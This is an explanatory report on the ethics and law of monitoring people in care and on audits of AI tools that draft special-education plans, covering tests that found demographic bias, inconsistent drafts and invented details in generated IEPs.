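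Frank worked nights on the railway for 30 years. He still gets up about three times a night and walks the corridor for a total of 40 minutes. In the past year he has fallen four times and bruised his hip. Staff have checked whether pain, his medication or needing the toilet is waking him, and found nothing. They now have to choose a setting for the lamp in his room.

| Alert setting | What the carer does | What Frank gains | What he loses |
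|---|---|---|---|
| When he sits on the edge of the bed | Settles him back into bed | Probably the fewest falls | His walk, and most of his privacy |
| When he leaves his room | Walks with him or keeps an eye on him | His walk, with help nearby | Some privacy |
| Only after a fall | Comes to help him up | The most freedom and privacy | Protection from a first bad fall |

The edge-of-bed setting would produce about 90 alerts a month for a man who falls once every three months. Staff might start to ignore them. The same NHS team had earlier tried cheaper radar sensors and found that false alarms wore staff out.

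Suppose staff respond every time, and this halves Frank's falls to two a year but leaves him only five minutes of walking a night. The home's records would show two fewer falls, but not that he had lost about 213 hours of walking a year or that his legs were getting weaker.

Choosing the fall-only setting isn't necessarily neglectful. Staff could keep the floor clear and offer Frank padded hip protectors. Capstick and colleagues cite a study in which wearable hip protectors reduced serious hip injuries without reducing falls, so staff can make falls less dangerous without making someone walk less. If Frank took blood thinners, though, a blow to the head could kill him, and the case for closer monitoring would be much stronger.

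For Frank as described, the alert when he leaves his room seems best, provided that someone is free to walk with him. If two carers are looking after 40 people, they may soon start putting him back to bed instead. The right setting therefore depends partly on staffing, which the software has no information about.

### Least restrictive care and the right to private life

Under the Mental Capacity Act 2005, which covers England and Wales, Frank can take the risk of walking at night if he has the capacity to decide about it, even if staff think the decision unwise. If he lacks that capacity, staff must act in his best interests. Under the least restrictive principle, they must first consider whether they can achieve their purpose just as effectively in a way that restricts his rights and freedom less.

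If staff define the purpose as preventing every fall, the edge-of-bed alert may well be the only effective option, but several less restrictive options could work if the purpose is to let Frank walk at night without serious injury. The Act also treats restricting his movement as restraint, even if he doesn't resist. Staff who steer him back to bed must reasonably believe that this is necessary to prevent harm to him, and steering him must be proportionate to how likely and serious that harm is.

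Restrictions can add up to a deprivation of liberty. In *Cheshire West* (2014), the Supreme Court held that this happens when a person who can't consent is under continuous supervision and control and isn't free to leave, even if they seem content. In October 2025 the court heard a case that challenged this approach. A lamp that monitors Frank all night could contribute to a deprivation of liberty if the doors are locked and staff control most of his day, though it wouldn't necessarily amount to one by itself.

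Under the Deprivation of Liberty Safeguards, which cover care homes and hospitals, the home must apply to the council. The council sends independent assessors and can authorise the arrangement for up to a year, with conditions such as a daily walk outside. Frank has a representative, and either of them can challenge the authorisation in the Court of Protection. If he lived in his own home, that court would have to authorise the deprivation of liberty.

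Article 8 of the European Convention on Human Rights protects private and family life and the home. A public body may interfere with this right only if the law allows it and doing so is a proportionate way to achieve a legitimate aim, such as protecting health. A stick figure is therefore easier to justify than a full image if it works as well. Full images are also easier to justify if they are used for a limited time. One home switched a resident's lamp to full images, after obtaining consent, and discovered that night-time fits were causing her falls. A home in this situation could switch back once it knew the cause.

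These principles don't settle every case. In Lacey's discussions with councils and suppliers, people were still asking how to judge whether monitoring is necessary, proportionate and the least intrusive option.

### Cameras installed by families

Suppose Ruth's daughter puts a camera in her mother's kitchen after the fall. It could show that Ruth has left the gas on, or that a care worker is leaving after ten minutes of a half-hour visit. It would also let the daughter watch Ruth eat breakfast, and record every visitor. Lacey's contributors thought practitioners might need clearer guidance on such cameras.

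If Ruth has the capacity to decide about the camera, the decision is hers, however worried her daughter is. She may agree only because she fears the alternative is a care home, so a social worker should ask her about it in private. If she lacks capacity, her daughter needs to consider what Ruth would want and whether something less intrusive, such as a gas shut-off valve, would be enough. Article 8 binds public bodies rather than relatives, but it becomes relevant if the council relies on the footage or makes the camera part of Ruth's care plan.

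A camera that covers the hob is much easier to defend than one in the bedroom, where a care worker helps Ruth undress. Staff at Kendal had a similar worry about the lamps, and one objected to a camera "always watching" during personal care. The manager reassured staff that the lamp was not there to monitor them, but this doesn't address the worry about residents.

### When monitoring shows a need for more care

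Lacey's contributors stressed that the purpose of monitoring should be proportionate care, and that it may show that someone needs more support. In one example, images from the lamps showed that a woman with unexplained bruises was regularly falling at night and getting herself back to bed. Staff switched on the night light and fitted a grab rail, and she fell much less often.

The same technology can justify less care. In a separate pilot, the NHS reduced overnight one-to-one support for six residents who had lamps, saving an average of £77,882 a year per resident. This is an improvement for some people, because it is hard to sleep with a stranger in the room. But 89% of managers in the main study hadn't reduced anyone's one-to-one care. One home tried reducing it for a resident at high risk of falling, who wandered out of the bedroom, beyond the lamp's view, and fell.

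Councils and the NHS have a financial reason to notice sensor data that suggests someone needs less care. If Ruth's bed sensor shows that she sleeps through the night, a reviewer may ask whether she still needs a night visit. But if it shows that she never uses the bed, somebody has to find out why, and she may need more help because she can no longer climb the stairs.

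## Tests of IEP generators: the same child, different plans

An IEP generator can produce a plan within seconds from one or two sentences that a teacher types about a child, whereas a bed sensor collects data about Ruth every night and a transcription tool starts from a conversation with her. Researchers have tested several IEP generators by entering the same invented pupil more than once, sometimes with one detail changed, and comparing the plans.

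### From a few words to a plan

MagicSchool, a set of AI tools for teachers, works roughly like this, as Smith, Obinna and colleagues explain in *From Chalkboards to Algorithms* (2025):

1. The teacher picks details such as the pupil's grade and disability, and types a few words about strengths and difficulties.
2. The software passes this to an LLM. It chooses automatically among several, including ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini.
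3. The LLM drafts a description of how the pupil is doing now, a set of measurable goals, and suggested accommodations.
4. The teacher edits the draft.

Playground IEP, a more specialised product, returns a goal for the year, three quarterly benchmarks and three activities for each benchmark. It also generates behaviour plans, which set out how staff should prevent and respond to difficult behaviour. Some teachers build their own tools. Education Week (2025) describes a ChatGPT bot, based on New York State's guidance, in which the user enters the pupil's disability category, behaviours and strengths, then answers follow-up questions.

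Suppose Leo's teacher types "autistic, good at maths, walks out of class three times a week". A generator might propose that he learn to stay in his seat for 20 minutes at a time. If he walks out because the room is too loud, he needs a quieter room, but her description doesn't mention the noise. The goal treats Leo's behaviour as the problem, an assumption his teacher didn't state and may not notice.

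### Georgetown's 200 plans

Smith and colleagues, students at Georgetown University in Washington, tested both products for a May 2025 report. They invented 20 pupils, each with a different disability, and generated 200 plans by varying the pupils' gender, race, grade or religion while keeping everything else the same. That is an average of ten plans per disability, although the characteristics they varied can combine in 72 ways. They don't say how many of the plans came from each product. Two people coded the plans independently, with 87% agreement.

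In the most striking example, they gave MagicSchool the same description of a 13-year-old autistic pupil twice, once as a boy and once as a girl. Neither description listed any interests, according to Mian and Obinna's *Schools Using AI Large Language Models to Meet Special Needs of Students*, a shorter account of the same tests. The boy's plan listed strengths in technology and science, while the girl's mentioned only strong interests in "specific subjects". A school that followed both plans might encourage the boy, but not the girl, to join a robotics club.

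But Mian and Obinna also entered many descriptions repeatedly without changing them, and never got the same plan twice, so a single pair can't show that gender caused the difference. To separate gender from chance, the students would have needed to compare many pairs, as the London study of care summaries did.

Smith and colleagues give one other pair of examples, for dyslexia. The girl's goal was to plan her paragraphs with graphic organisers (charts for arranging ideas), and the boy's was to read aloud at grade level. They see a pattern in which MagicSchool "sometimes" describes boys in terms of achievement and girls in terms of support, but they don't report how often. IEPs usually contain several goals, so the girl's plan may have had a reading goal too.

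The amount of evidence varies a good deal between the findings:

| Finding | Product | Published evidence |
|---|---|---|
| Science and technology for the boy only | MagicSchool | One pair of plans |
| Most goals set at 80% success | MagicSchool | Percentages for three groups of disabilities, without the number of plans in each |
| Identical descriptions never gave identical plans | Both | An unstated number of repeats, with three versions of one plan quoted |
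| Missing facts invented | Playground IEP | Ten blank descriptions, plus single examples |
| Women's history for girls | Playground IEP | An unstated number of plans |

The last finding is that goals in social science varied with the pupil's gender. A girl's goals centred on women's contributions to history, and a non-binary pupil's on those of non-binary and LGBTQ+ people. Both plans gave less attention to the pupil's disability. Plans for a boy, or a pupil of unstated gender, had no such theme. A history lesson about women doesn't help a girl with ADHD to concentrate, though it may be a good idea for the whole class.

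Mian and Obinna conclude that the plans reflect bias that may violate civil rights law. The published examples justify further testing, but they are too few to establish a pattern by gender. Smith and colleagues found no trend by race or religion in Playground IEP's plans. They also credit MagicSchool with matching accommodations to disabilities, such as reading support for dyslexia and adapted equipment for physical disabilities.

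### Different plans for one pupil, and plans for nobody

The evidence of inconsistency is stronger for Playground IEP, because its plans differed in ways that could affect what a school has to do. The students repeatedly entered the same description of a ten-year-old Jewish pupil with ADHD. One plan let the pupil observe religious holidays "without academic penalty". Another allowed time for them "without impacting academic responsibilities", which could mean the pupil still had to meet every deadline. A third included no time off and proposed a monthly religious discussion group.

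An IEP is legally binding, so the family's rights could depend on which draft the teacher happened to get. Two teachers writing about one child would also produce different plans, but they could explain the difference if the parents asked.

The students also entered a single space ten times instead of a description. Without prompting for more information, Playground IEP wrote goals for an invented fifth-grade pupil who needed to work on "self-regulation". Its behaviour plan tool gave the name Jordan to an unnamed 16-year-old with a chronic illness. A teacher would spot a wrong name or grade at once, but might easily miss a plausible addition, such as the sensory problems and difficulty with transitions that MagicSchool gave to autistic pupils when nobody had mentioned them. Many autistic children have these difficulties, but an IEP should record whether this child does.

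Both companies made teachers responsible for checking the output. In its terms of service, MagicSchool recommended an "80/20" rule, in which the AI does 80% of the work and the teacher refines the rest. Its warning to check for bias appeared only the first time a teacher opened the tool. In its own terms, Playground IEP told users to review everything, but the tool displayed no reminder to do so.

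### The 80% goal

IEP goals need a measure of success, such as answering questions about a story correctly 80% of the time. MagicSchool used the 80% figure in 87% of its plans for physical disabilities, 90% of those for learning disabilities and 88% of those for mental health conditions, although nothing in the descriptions suggested it.

Whether 80% is a sensible target depends on the skill and the child. If Leo is learning to cross the road to his bus stop, getting it wrong two times in ten could kill him. If he is learning to start conversations, 80% may be more than most nine-year-olds manage. A girl who already reads 78% of words correctly would hardly have to improve, while one who reads 20% might miss the target all year despite excellent progress.

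Choosing the figure requires a judgement about how much to expect of a child and how much failure she can tolerate. The generator's default reflects one such judgement, but it looks technical and is familiar enough that few people would question it.

People who write IEPs by hand also overuse the 80% target, as both Georgetown accounts acknowledge, and the tools may well have learned this from them. It is hard to see how anyone could tailor a target to a pupil from a few lines that don't include her current score. A better generator would ask for the score and leave the target blank until the user entered it.

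### Khanmigo and the pupil who was good at sports

Khan Academy, a non-profit that offers online lessons, has an AI assistant called Khanmigo, which includes an IEP Assistant. *Autoscoring Anticlimax* (Hardy, 2026), a study mainly about software that marks short answers, reports an experiment on the IEP Assistant in an appendix.

The form had four boxes. Hardy entered "third grade math class" as the setting, "struggling in class" as the difficulty and "good at sports" as the strength. In the box for the disability, Hardy wrote only that the pupil was Black, Hispanic or White.

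Unlike the Georgetown students, Hardy got identical plans from identical input, probably because Khan Academy had set the randomness at or near zero. Hardy got different plans by adding spaces to the text, which changed how the model divided it into tokens without changing its meaning. In July 2024 Hardy generated 27 plans for each group, removed duplicates and six plans that were about sixth-grade reading, and coded the remaining 69 by hand.

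| Share of plans that included | Black (25 plans) | Hispanic (23) | White (21) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Small-group or one-to-one teaching by the teacher | 28% | 43% | 81% |
| Tutoring by someone else | 4% | 0% | 29% |
| Games or opportunities for play in maths | 48% | 35% | 76% |
| Timers to keep the pupil on task | 48% | 4% | 10% |
| Consistent routines | 60% | 30% | 5% |
| Short-term behaviour goals | 68% | 61% | 24% |
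| Rewards for good behaviour | 100% | 100% | 100% |

The form said the pupil was struggling, which could mean he found the maths hard or he misbehaved. Khanmigo's plans for White pupils mostly offered more teaching, while those for Black pupils put more emphasis on controlling misbehaviour that nobody had reported. Extra teaching is among the most expensive things a school can provide.

Hardy compared the groups on 19 measures, three of which appeared in every plan. Of the other 16, 11 differed by more than chance would usually produce, compared with about one expected if race had no effect. The test assumes that the plans are independent, which isn't quite true of plans that differ only because of a few spaces, but the largest gaps are probably too wide for this to explain.

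It is less clear how far the result applies to real use. A teacher is unlikely to type a child's race where the form asks for a disability, and with so little other information, the model may have relied on race more than it would with a full description. Hardy accepts that the inputs were deliberately poor, but objects that nobody can say which wording would reliably avoid the bias. The experiment also included no plans for a pupil of unstated race, so it can't show which group's plans differed from what Khanmigo would normally write. Nobody seems to have published a repeat of the experiment on a later version.

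### What a teacher can see in one plan

Khanmigo's plans were stable, but they still differed by race. As with the rankings of homeless households, consistency doesn't rule out bias. A teacher who entered the same details about a Black pupil twice and got the same plan might still reasonably take this as a sign that the tool was reliable.

Reading the plan carefully wouldn't help much either. Every plan included rewards for good behaviour, group activities and movement-based maths, and Hardy notes that they all had the same format and confident tone. Plans for one group include timers and routines far more often, but a reader can't see that pattern in a single plan, which could be right for that particular child.

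A suspicious teacher might run the form once for a Black pupil and once for a White one. At the rates in the table, only the White pupil would get small-group teaching in about 58% of such pairs. Both pupils or neither would get it in 36%, and only the Black pupil would in 5%. So in roughly two tests out of five, the teacher would see no gap or a reversed one, even though the real gap is very large. Comparing her real pupils' plans doesn't help her see it, because those pupils differ in much more than race.

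A school district that keeps its drafts could look for patterns across hundreds of them, and a company could run a paired test before releasing each new version. But neither can compare the plan with the child, as the teacher can. Mian and Obinna suggest that generators produce bullet points instead of finished prose, so that a qualified person has to think about each suggestion and write it up. This would save less time, but it might stop a teacher from accepting a plan simply because it reads well.

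### Generated behaviour plans

Common Sense Media (2025), a non-profit that reviews technology used by children, found the same problem when it assessed four AI assistants for teachers. Chalkbeat's *AI teacher tools display racial bias when generating student behavior plans* (2025) describes the test. The researchers asked MagicSchool and Google's Gemini for ways to handle an aggressive pupil who struggled with reading. They ran the prompt 50 times with typically white American names and 50 times with typically Black American names, half of them male and half female.

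For Annie, Gemini recommended calm, "non-escalating" responses and consistent positive reinforcement. For Lakeesha, it recommended "immediate" responses to aggression and reinforcement for desired behaviour. For Kareem, it recommended only defining expectations and teaching him other ways to behave.

Chalkbeat calls the plans for Black-coded names more punitive, which seems a little strong for these examples, since an immediate response needn't be harsh and none of them includes a punishment. Kareem's plan may be the most worrying, because it gives his teacher almost no guidance on what to do when he hits someone. Robbie Torney, who runs Common Sense Media's AI programmes, said he had thought the plans for Black-coded names "pretty good" when he read them individually. *Are AI Teacher Assistants Reliable?* (Prothero, 2025) reports that Torney noticed the differences only when he compared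 the whole samples.

Google and MagicSchool both said they couldn't reproduce the result, though neither seems to have published its own test. Google switched off the shortcut that suggested this kind of prompt anyway. MagicSchool pointed out that it tells teachers not to enter pupils' names. Leaving out the name is sensible, takes no extra effort and also protects the child's privacy.

Common Sense Media's *AI Teacher Assistants* goes further and advises teachers not to generate IEPs or behaviour plans with AI at all, because such documents require information from many sources over a long time and the tools work from very little. This objection would apply even if a generator treated every group alike.

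### Deficits and low expectations

A teacher can leave out Leo's name and race but not his disability, because the plan is about it. If a model associates a disability with low ability, that association can affect every goal.

The Georgetown students rated how strongly MagicSchool's plans emphasised strengths and deficits, each apparently out of ten. Plans for mental health conditions sometimes scored 5 for strengths and 9 for deficits. Plans for autism and for physical and learning disabilities scored 6 and 8, and those for complex neurological conditions scored 7 for both. The ratings depend on the students' judgement, and the differences are modest. Still, a teacher who reads mostly about a girl's "avoidance" may expect less of her than one who reads that she understands the work when she has support.

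However, a plan has to show why a pupil needs help. If Leo's plan dwelt on his gift for maths and barely mentioned how hard he finds it to follow spoken instructions, the school might cut his speech therapy. Ruth also risked losing help when a summary made her sound independent. A plan should probably state the difficulty plainly and then say what the child can do with help.

Two recent studies suggest that model outputs reflect lower expectations of disabled pupils, though neither study tested IEPs. In *Marked Pedagogies*, Tan, Phalen and Demszky (2026) used four LLMs to comment on 600 essays by 13- and 14-year-olds, changing only what the prompt said about the writer. When it said that the pupil had a learning disability, the comments tended to contain more praise, less substantive criticism and wording that implied limited ability. Praise alone doesn't show a pupil how to fix her argument.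 Earlier research cited in the paper found similar habits among teachers.

In *Compounding Disadvantage*, Gupta, Patil and colleagues (2026) asked four models to explain mathematics and science problems to invented students, mostly at college level. Most of the models gave simpler explanations when the profile described the student as disabled. The profiles didn't say what the disability was, so a wheelchair user could have got a simpler explanation of algebra for no reason.

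In Prothero's article, Torney gives the example of a struggling reader whose teacher uses AI to make texts easier. This can help with a particular lesson, but a child who reads only easy texts all year won't catch up with the class. The people who know the child should decide whether catching up is the goal, but a generator that simplifies by default biases the plan against it.

### Goals for an autistic child

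Some goals for autistic children mainly teach them to appear non-autistic. Autistic people often call this masking, and research links it to poor mental health. The goals below, invented for Leo, show how one observation can lead to different aims.

| What Leo does | A goal that hides it | Another possible aim |
|---|---|---|
| Looks away when people talk to him | Makes eye contact in 80% of conversations | Shows that he has understood, in whatever way suits him |
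| Flaps his hands when he is excited | Keeps his hands still in class | None, because it harms nobody |
| Eats lunch alone | Sits with a group every day | Can ask to join a group when he wants to |

Eye contact is easy to count, so it fits the standard form of a measurable goal better than understanding does. Leo's parents might still want him to learn it, because other children can be unkind to those who seem different. That is a serious reason, but acting on it means weighing his comfort now against how others may treat him, and an adult should do that openly and with Leo.

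The published tests of IEP generators didn't count goals like these. The closest evidence is a study of advice to autistic people, *Are we writing an advice column for Spock here?* (2026). Wohn, Çarık and colleagues wrote everyday dilemmas with two options, such as whether to join colleagues for a drink or go home and rest. Six LLMs answered each one with and without a statement that the user was autistic, producing 345,000 responses.

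Mentioning autism made the models about 2.4 times as likely, on average, to advise turning down a social invitation. For Claude 3.5 Haiku, the rate rose from 15.5% to 74.4%. Most models also became more likely to advise against dates, confrontations and trying new things. Mentioning autism had little or no such effect on answers to questions about honesty or intelligence. All six models are now old, and nobody seems to have repeated the test with the leading models of late 2026.

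Wohn and colleagues then showed examples to 11 autistic adults, who disagreed about whether the advice was good. One was furious that a model had discouraged an autistic user from asking someone out. Another appreciated the caution and didn't want to be "pushed into something that would lead to burnout". A third complained of advice to "hold back, blend in, conceal". Some judged the advice more kindly after reading the model's explanation. A well-worded rationale in a draft IEP might similarly reassure a teacher.

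A generator with the same tendencies could fail Leo by teaching him to sit at the group table and hide his discomfort, or by concluding that autistic children prefer to be alone and dropping the idea of making a friend. Both plans would sound considerate, but neither would depend on whether Leo wants company at lunch.

More information about the child might help. *Automated IEP Generation from Traditional Chinese Parent-Teacher Interviews via Corpus-Grounded Feature Diffusion* (2026) describes a Taiwanese system that drafts goals from a transcript of a parent-teacher conversation instead of a short description. The transcript gives the model far more detail, but the developers still list invented content among the risks of using generative AI for this work. The system is for preschool children, so it makes sense to rely on what adults say, but somebody could also ask Leo himself, since he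 is nine.

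## AI-drafted education plans in schools: use, quality and law

When Common Sense Media advised teachers not to generate IEPs with AI, many American teachers were already using it for exactly that. The best figures come from Laird, Dwyer and Quay-de la Vallee (2025), in *Hand in Hand*, a survey report by the Center for Democracy and Technology (CDT), a non-profit that works on technology and civil rights. Of 275 licensed special education teachers, 57% said they had used AI in 2024–25 to help with IEPs or 504 plans, up from 39% the year before. (A 504 plan lists accommodations for a disabled pupil who doesn't need special education.)

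| How teachers used AI for these plans | Share of special education teachers |
|---|---|
| To find trends in a pupil's progress and help set goals | 31% |
| To summarise a plan | 30% |
| To choose accommodations | 28% |
| To write only the narrative part | 21% |
| To write a whole plan | 15% |

The last figure was 8% a year earlier. It is a share of all the special education teachers surveyed, so it represents about 41 people, or roughly a quarter of those who used AI for plans. It doesn't distinguish teachers who rewrote half the draft from those who pasted it straight into the pupil's file.

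Some of the rise may come from a change in the question. CDT first asked whether teachers had used "ChatGPT or another generative AI platform", but in the second survey it asked about AI in general, which covers more products. Adding 504 plans to the question probably made little difference, because CDT asked part of the sample about IEPs alone and got similar answers. An increase of 18 percentage points is also too large to explain by chance in samples of this size. But all the teachers taught grades 6 to 12, so the survey can't show what happens in a primary school like Leo's.

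Nobody seems to have published a newer figure for IEPs. Growth in AI use among teachers generally may have slowed. Education Week's *Why Teacher AI Use Has Plateaued, and What Could Come Next* (2026) reports that 62% of 590 teachers were using AI tools in their classrooms in autumn 2026, compared with 61% the year before. However, a survey by the research organisation RAND found a large rise in the use of AI tools for maths teaching.

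Special education teachers understandably want the help. Elizabeth Bettini of Boston University has found that they work about 10 hours a week outside the school day, largely on paperwork and case management (Blad, 2025, *Teachers Are Using AI to Help Write IEPs. Advocates Have Concerns*). Many schools set aside no time for writing IEPs.

In the CDT survey, 64% of parents whose child had an IEP or 504 plan thought it was a good idea for AI to help teachers with "developing or informing" the plan, and 73% were worried about their child's privacy. Parents who supported AI helping teachers wouldn't necessarily accept a plan written entirely by AI.

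### What the quality studies measured

NPR's *Overworked and understaffed* (2026) reports that research from the University of Virginia, the University of Central Florida and elsewhere has found that AI, used appropriately, can help teachers write IEPs of equal or higher quality. The study by Danielle Waterfield at Virginia and Olivia Coleman at Central Florida supports the claim of equal quality but not the claim of higher quality.

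The study involved 56 special educators from 22 states. According to Edutopia, experienced teachers wrote goals based on a pupil's profile, then used a chatbot to draft goals from the same information. Blad reports that experienced special educators rated both kinds of goal on points such as whether teachers in different classes could adapt and use them, and the ratings showed no statistical difference. The chatbot method was much faster, even counting the time teachers spent reviewing and changing the drafts.

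This result is useful but has limits. Neither Blad nor Edutopia says whether the raters knew which goals ChatGPT had helped to write, and raters who knew might have marked those goals up or down according to their opinion of AI. The teachers had also written their own goals for the pupil before they opened the chatbot, so they were probably better at judging its suggestions than someone who starts with its draft. And a study of 56 people could easily miss a small difference in quality, so "no statistical difference" doesn't prove that the goals were equally good.

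The study rated goals, which are only one part of an IEP. It didn't test whether AI chooses the right amount of speech therapy or describes a child accurately.

The evidence that education plan goals written with AI are rated higher comes mainly from a randomised study by Rakap and Balikci, *Enhancing IEP Goal Development for Preschoolers with Autism* (2024). They assigned 30 special education teachers of autistic preschool children to write goals with or without ChatGPT. Both groups got written guidance on what makes a good goal. The ChatGPT group's goals scored higher on a standard rating instrument, which Government Technology describes as a scale from 0 to 10.

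But teachers with ChatGPT also wrote more goals about communication and self-care, while the others wrote more about early academic skills and behaviour. Some people might prefer the first set for a four-year-old, but choosing between learning to dress and learning to count is a judgement about what matters in a child's life, and that judgement may have shifted without any teacher deciding to change it. With only 15 teachers in each group, the difference could also reflect chance or the particular children the teachers had in mind.

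In a related study, novice teachers who used AI wrote goals in less time, and the goals also got higher ratings. Perhaps AI helps inexperienced writers most, since the experienced teachers in the Virginia study gained speed but not quality. That would be useful because, as Coleman told Blad, many teachers don't feel ready to write IEPs alone when they finish training.

Human-written IEPs are a fairly low standard for comparison. The software that schools have used for years offers drop-down menus of ready-made goals. Coleman has been reviewing 1,100 anonymised plans written before ChatGPT and can often tell when the same teacher wrote several of them, because the language and objectives repeat.

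### What a rating of the writing leaves out

Rating instruments for IEP goals mostly check whether a goal is specific, measurable and realistic, and has a date. These qualities matter, because nobody can tell whether a school has met a vague goal. They don't establish that the goal is right for the child. Here are three invented goals for Leo, who is good at maths and walks out of class when it gets too loud:

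| Goal | Rating as a piece of writing | Does it suit Leo? |
|---|---|---|
| By June, solves two-step maths problems correctly 9 times in 10 | High | No, because he can already do it |
| By June, shows a card to ask for a break instead of walking out, 4 times in 5 | High | Yes, if the school has somewhere quiet for him to go |
| Feels less frightened at school | Low, because it has no measure or date | It may matter to him more than either of the others |

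A rater could reject the first goal only if the profile showed that Leo had already mastered these problems. The instrument may well include a question about whether a goal is relevant, but the rater can answer it only for the child described in the profile. The third goal would lose marks, so a teacher who wanted a high score might drop it. She would do better to keep the aim and measure it, for example by asking Leo once a week.

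In an interview with Government Technology, Harkins-Brown similarly distinguishes procedural compliance (getting the required parts of the document right) from substantive compliance (making sure it reflects what the child needs). Harkins-Brown hopes that if AI handles the first, the team will have more time for the second. That could happen, but the quality studies measured only the documents, not what teachers did with the time they saved.

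To test suitability directly, researchers could have teachers write goals for real pupils with and without AI, then ask each pupil's parents and another teacher who knows the pupil to choose between them without knowing which used AI. A year later, they could check which pupils had made progress that their families cared about. This would take much longer than rating paragraphs, and nobody seems to have done it yet.

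Coleman argues that even if AI-drafted plans are only as good as those written without AI, they save time that teachers can spend face to face with pupils. Mary Acebu, a Californian teacher interviewed by NPR, used to reach her classroom at 6:30 and often took paperwork home after dark. With AI, she now has time to talk to her pupils, and one boy who couldn't read at the start of seventh grade is reading. We can't conclude from one teacher's story that AI caused this, but Coleman's argument is good as long as the teacher still does the thinking she used to do while writing the plans.

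### Mesquite's tool

Mesquite, a school district of about 38,000 pupils near Dallas, Texas, has tried to keep that thinking with its teachers. Peetz Stephens (2026), in *How AI Tools Halved This District's IEP Prep Time*, describes Solara, a tool the district developed with the software company Panorama Education. It collects information about a pupil from the district's computer systems and flags patterns, such as falling attendance or difficulty in a subject. It also compares the draft with an IEP template and highlights parts the teacher has forgotten.

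According to Matthew Morris, who runs special education in the district, the tool doesn't dictate what help a pupil needs, and it flags missing information instead of inventing it. It differs on both points from the generators in the Georgetown tests, one of which invented a pupil from an empty description.

| Task | Mesquite's tool | A full-plan generator |
|---|---|---|
| Gathering facts | Pulls them from district records | Works from what the teacher types |
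| Missing information | Flags the gap | May fill it with something plausible |
| Setting goals | The teacher writes them, using the trends | Proposes them for the teacher to edit |
| Choosing support | Leaves it to the teacher and the team | Often proposes that too |

Suppose Leo misses school on four Thursdays out of six. Mesquite's tool could show his teacher the pattern, and she might realise that the noisy whole-school assembly is on Thursdays. A generator given only the words "often absent on Thursdays" might write a goal of 95% attendance, with stickers as a reward. His teacher could still question the goal and correct it, but she would have more reason to ask why he was absent if she saw only the pattern.

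The division isn't perfectly clean, because the tool also helps teachers with drafting and may supply some of the wording. Deciding which patterns to flag is also a judgement. School systems record absences and marks far more reliably than whether a child has a friend, so a teacher who starts from the flags may give too much weight to what the district records.

Over 11 months, teachers reported that the tool had cut the time for each IEP from "up to three hours" to about 45 minutes. That is a cut of three-quarters for a plan that took the full three hours, but the article's headline gives the cut as half, which would fit a usual time of 90 minutes. A teacher who writes 20 plans a year would save 45 hours in the first case and 15 in the second. Other estimates of the starting point are much higher. *Automated IEP Generation from Traditional Chinese Parent-Teacher Interviews via Corpus-Grounded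 Feature Diffusion* cites 6 to 10 hours for drafting one American IEP, so the estimates evidently cover different work. As with the transcription pilots in English councils, the published result is about time and doesn't include a check on the plans.

Mesquite's approach gives students less privacy. A teacher can describe Leo to a chatbot without naming him, but a tool that searches his records needs his identity. Amelia Vance, who heads the Public Interest Privacy Center, told Peetz Stephens that storing information in more places gives people more places to steal it from. She also worries that AI may give too much weight to one detail. She once asked an AI system to prioritise her bills, and it later based answers on the assumption that she was bad with money. She discovered this only by reading the system's reasoning. A single suspension in Leo's first year could similarly affect what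 a tool highlights about him, and his parents would be unable to see its reasoning.

Morris responds to the privacy worry by saying that staff were already using AI and that he feared they were putting pupils' details into ChatGPT. That is a strong argument for giving staff an approved tool, but a weaker one for not telling families. The district sent families no separate notice, on the grounds that the tool supports existing administrative work and doesn't change how the district develops IEPs.

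### What the law requires of an IEP

The Individuals with Disabilities Education Act (IDEA), the federal law behind IEPs, entitles eligible children to a free appropriate public education, and the IEP sets out what that means for each child. The plan must describe how the child is doing now, set measurable goals for the year, explain how the school will measure progress, and list the services the child will get, including how often and for how long. In *Endrew F.* (2017), the Supreme Court held that the plan must aim for progress appropriate in light of the child's circumstances.

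The team that writes the plan includes the parents, a special education teacher, someone who knows what the district can provide, someone who can explain what the test results mean for teaching and, usually, one of the child's ordinary teachers. The child joins when appropriate. Foo Law Lab (2025), the Georgetown University group that ran some of the generator tests, stresses that writing the plan is ordinarily collaborative.

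If parents disagree with the school, they can try mediation, complain to the state, or ask for a due process hearing, in which an independent officer hears evidence and decides. They generally have two years to ask for a hearing from when they knew, or should have known, about the problem. If they lose, they can go to court.

None of this bans AI, and no court seems to have decided yet whether an AI-drafted IEP breaks the law. Whether a plan is lawful depends on its content and how the team reached it. A teacher is unlikely to breach IDEA by asking a chatbot to tidy her sentences, but might do so without AI if she copies last year's goals by hand for six different children. Still, AI drafting makes some breaches easier.

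The most obvious legal risk is a plan that isn't individual. K-12 Dive reports that CDT has warned of possible IDEA violations. CDT reasons that a plan based on very little information about the pupil, and barely edited by a teacher, probably wouldn't meet the law's requirements. A Salt Lake City dispute that didn't involve AI concerns the same principle. According to KSL's *Federal court victory for teen with Down syndrome sparks hope*, the school district tried in 2019 to place a boy called Henry in a separate class for pupils with severe disabilities. His lawyers argue that the district based this decision on his diagnosis without assessing him as an individual. A federal judge dismissed the case in 2023, and an appeals court has since reversed that decision, which revives the claim but doesn't prove it. The same objection applies to an AI tool that turns the word "autistic" into a set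 of goals.

AI drafts may also weaken parents' part in the decision. A school may bring a draft to the meeting, but courts have ruled against schools that had made up their minds beforehand. A generated draft can look like a final decision even though it isn't one. Leo's mother may arrive wanting to talk about his having nobody to play with and find eight polished pages about staying on task. She is entitled to disagree with all of them, but that would be easier if the teacher had asked what she wanted before generating the draft.

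Invented details could also mean that parts of the plan aren't based on evidence. If a draft says Leo has a handwriting problem he doesn't have, and nobody notices, the school is legally required to spend time on it that he could have spent on something else.

The Family Educational Rights and Privacy Act limits how schools share pupils' records, and a teacher who pastes a psychologist's report into a personal chatbot account may be disclosing it unlawfully. Coleman advises leaving out a child's birth date, address and school. James Basham, a special education professor at the University of Kansas, told Peetz Stephens that descriptions of a pupil's skills and difficulties are more useful than a name or race. Leaving out race also removes one known source of bias in generated plans.

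### Wilkes v. Canyons School District

The best-documented special education case involving AI is *Wilkes v. Canyons School District*, in which the U.S. District Court for the District of Utah issued an order on 17 March 2026. It concerns the parents' lawyers rather than the school's plan. Most of the background below is what the parents allege.

An autistic boy got an IEP in kindergarten, in 2017. In May 2023 the district decided that he no longer qualified and gave him a 504 plan. His parents objected that the decision was "premeditated", that no special education or general education teacher was on the team, and that the new plan took minutes to write. In sixth grade he failed several subjects and began refusing to go to school. The district restored his IEP in May 2024, but by September he had stopped attending. A hearing officer rejected his parents' complaint in March 2025, and they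 sued. As far as the order shows, nobody used AI to write any of his plans, so schools can apparently produce hasty plans without it.

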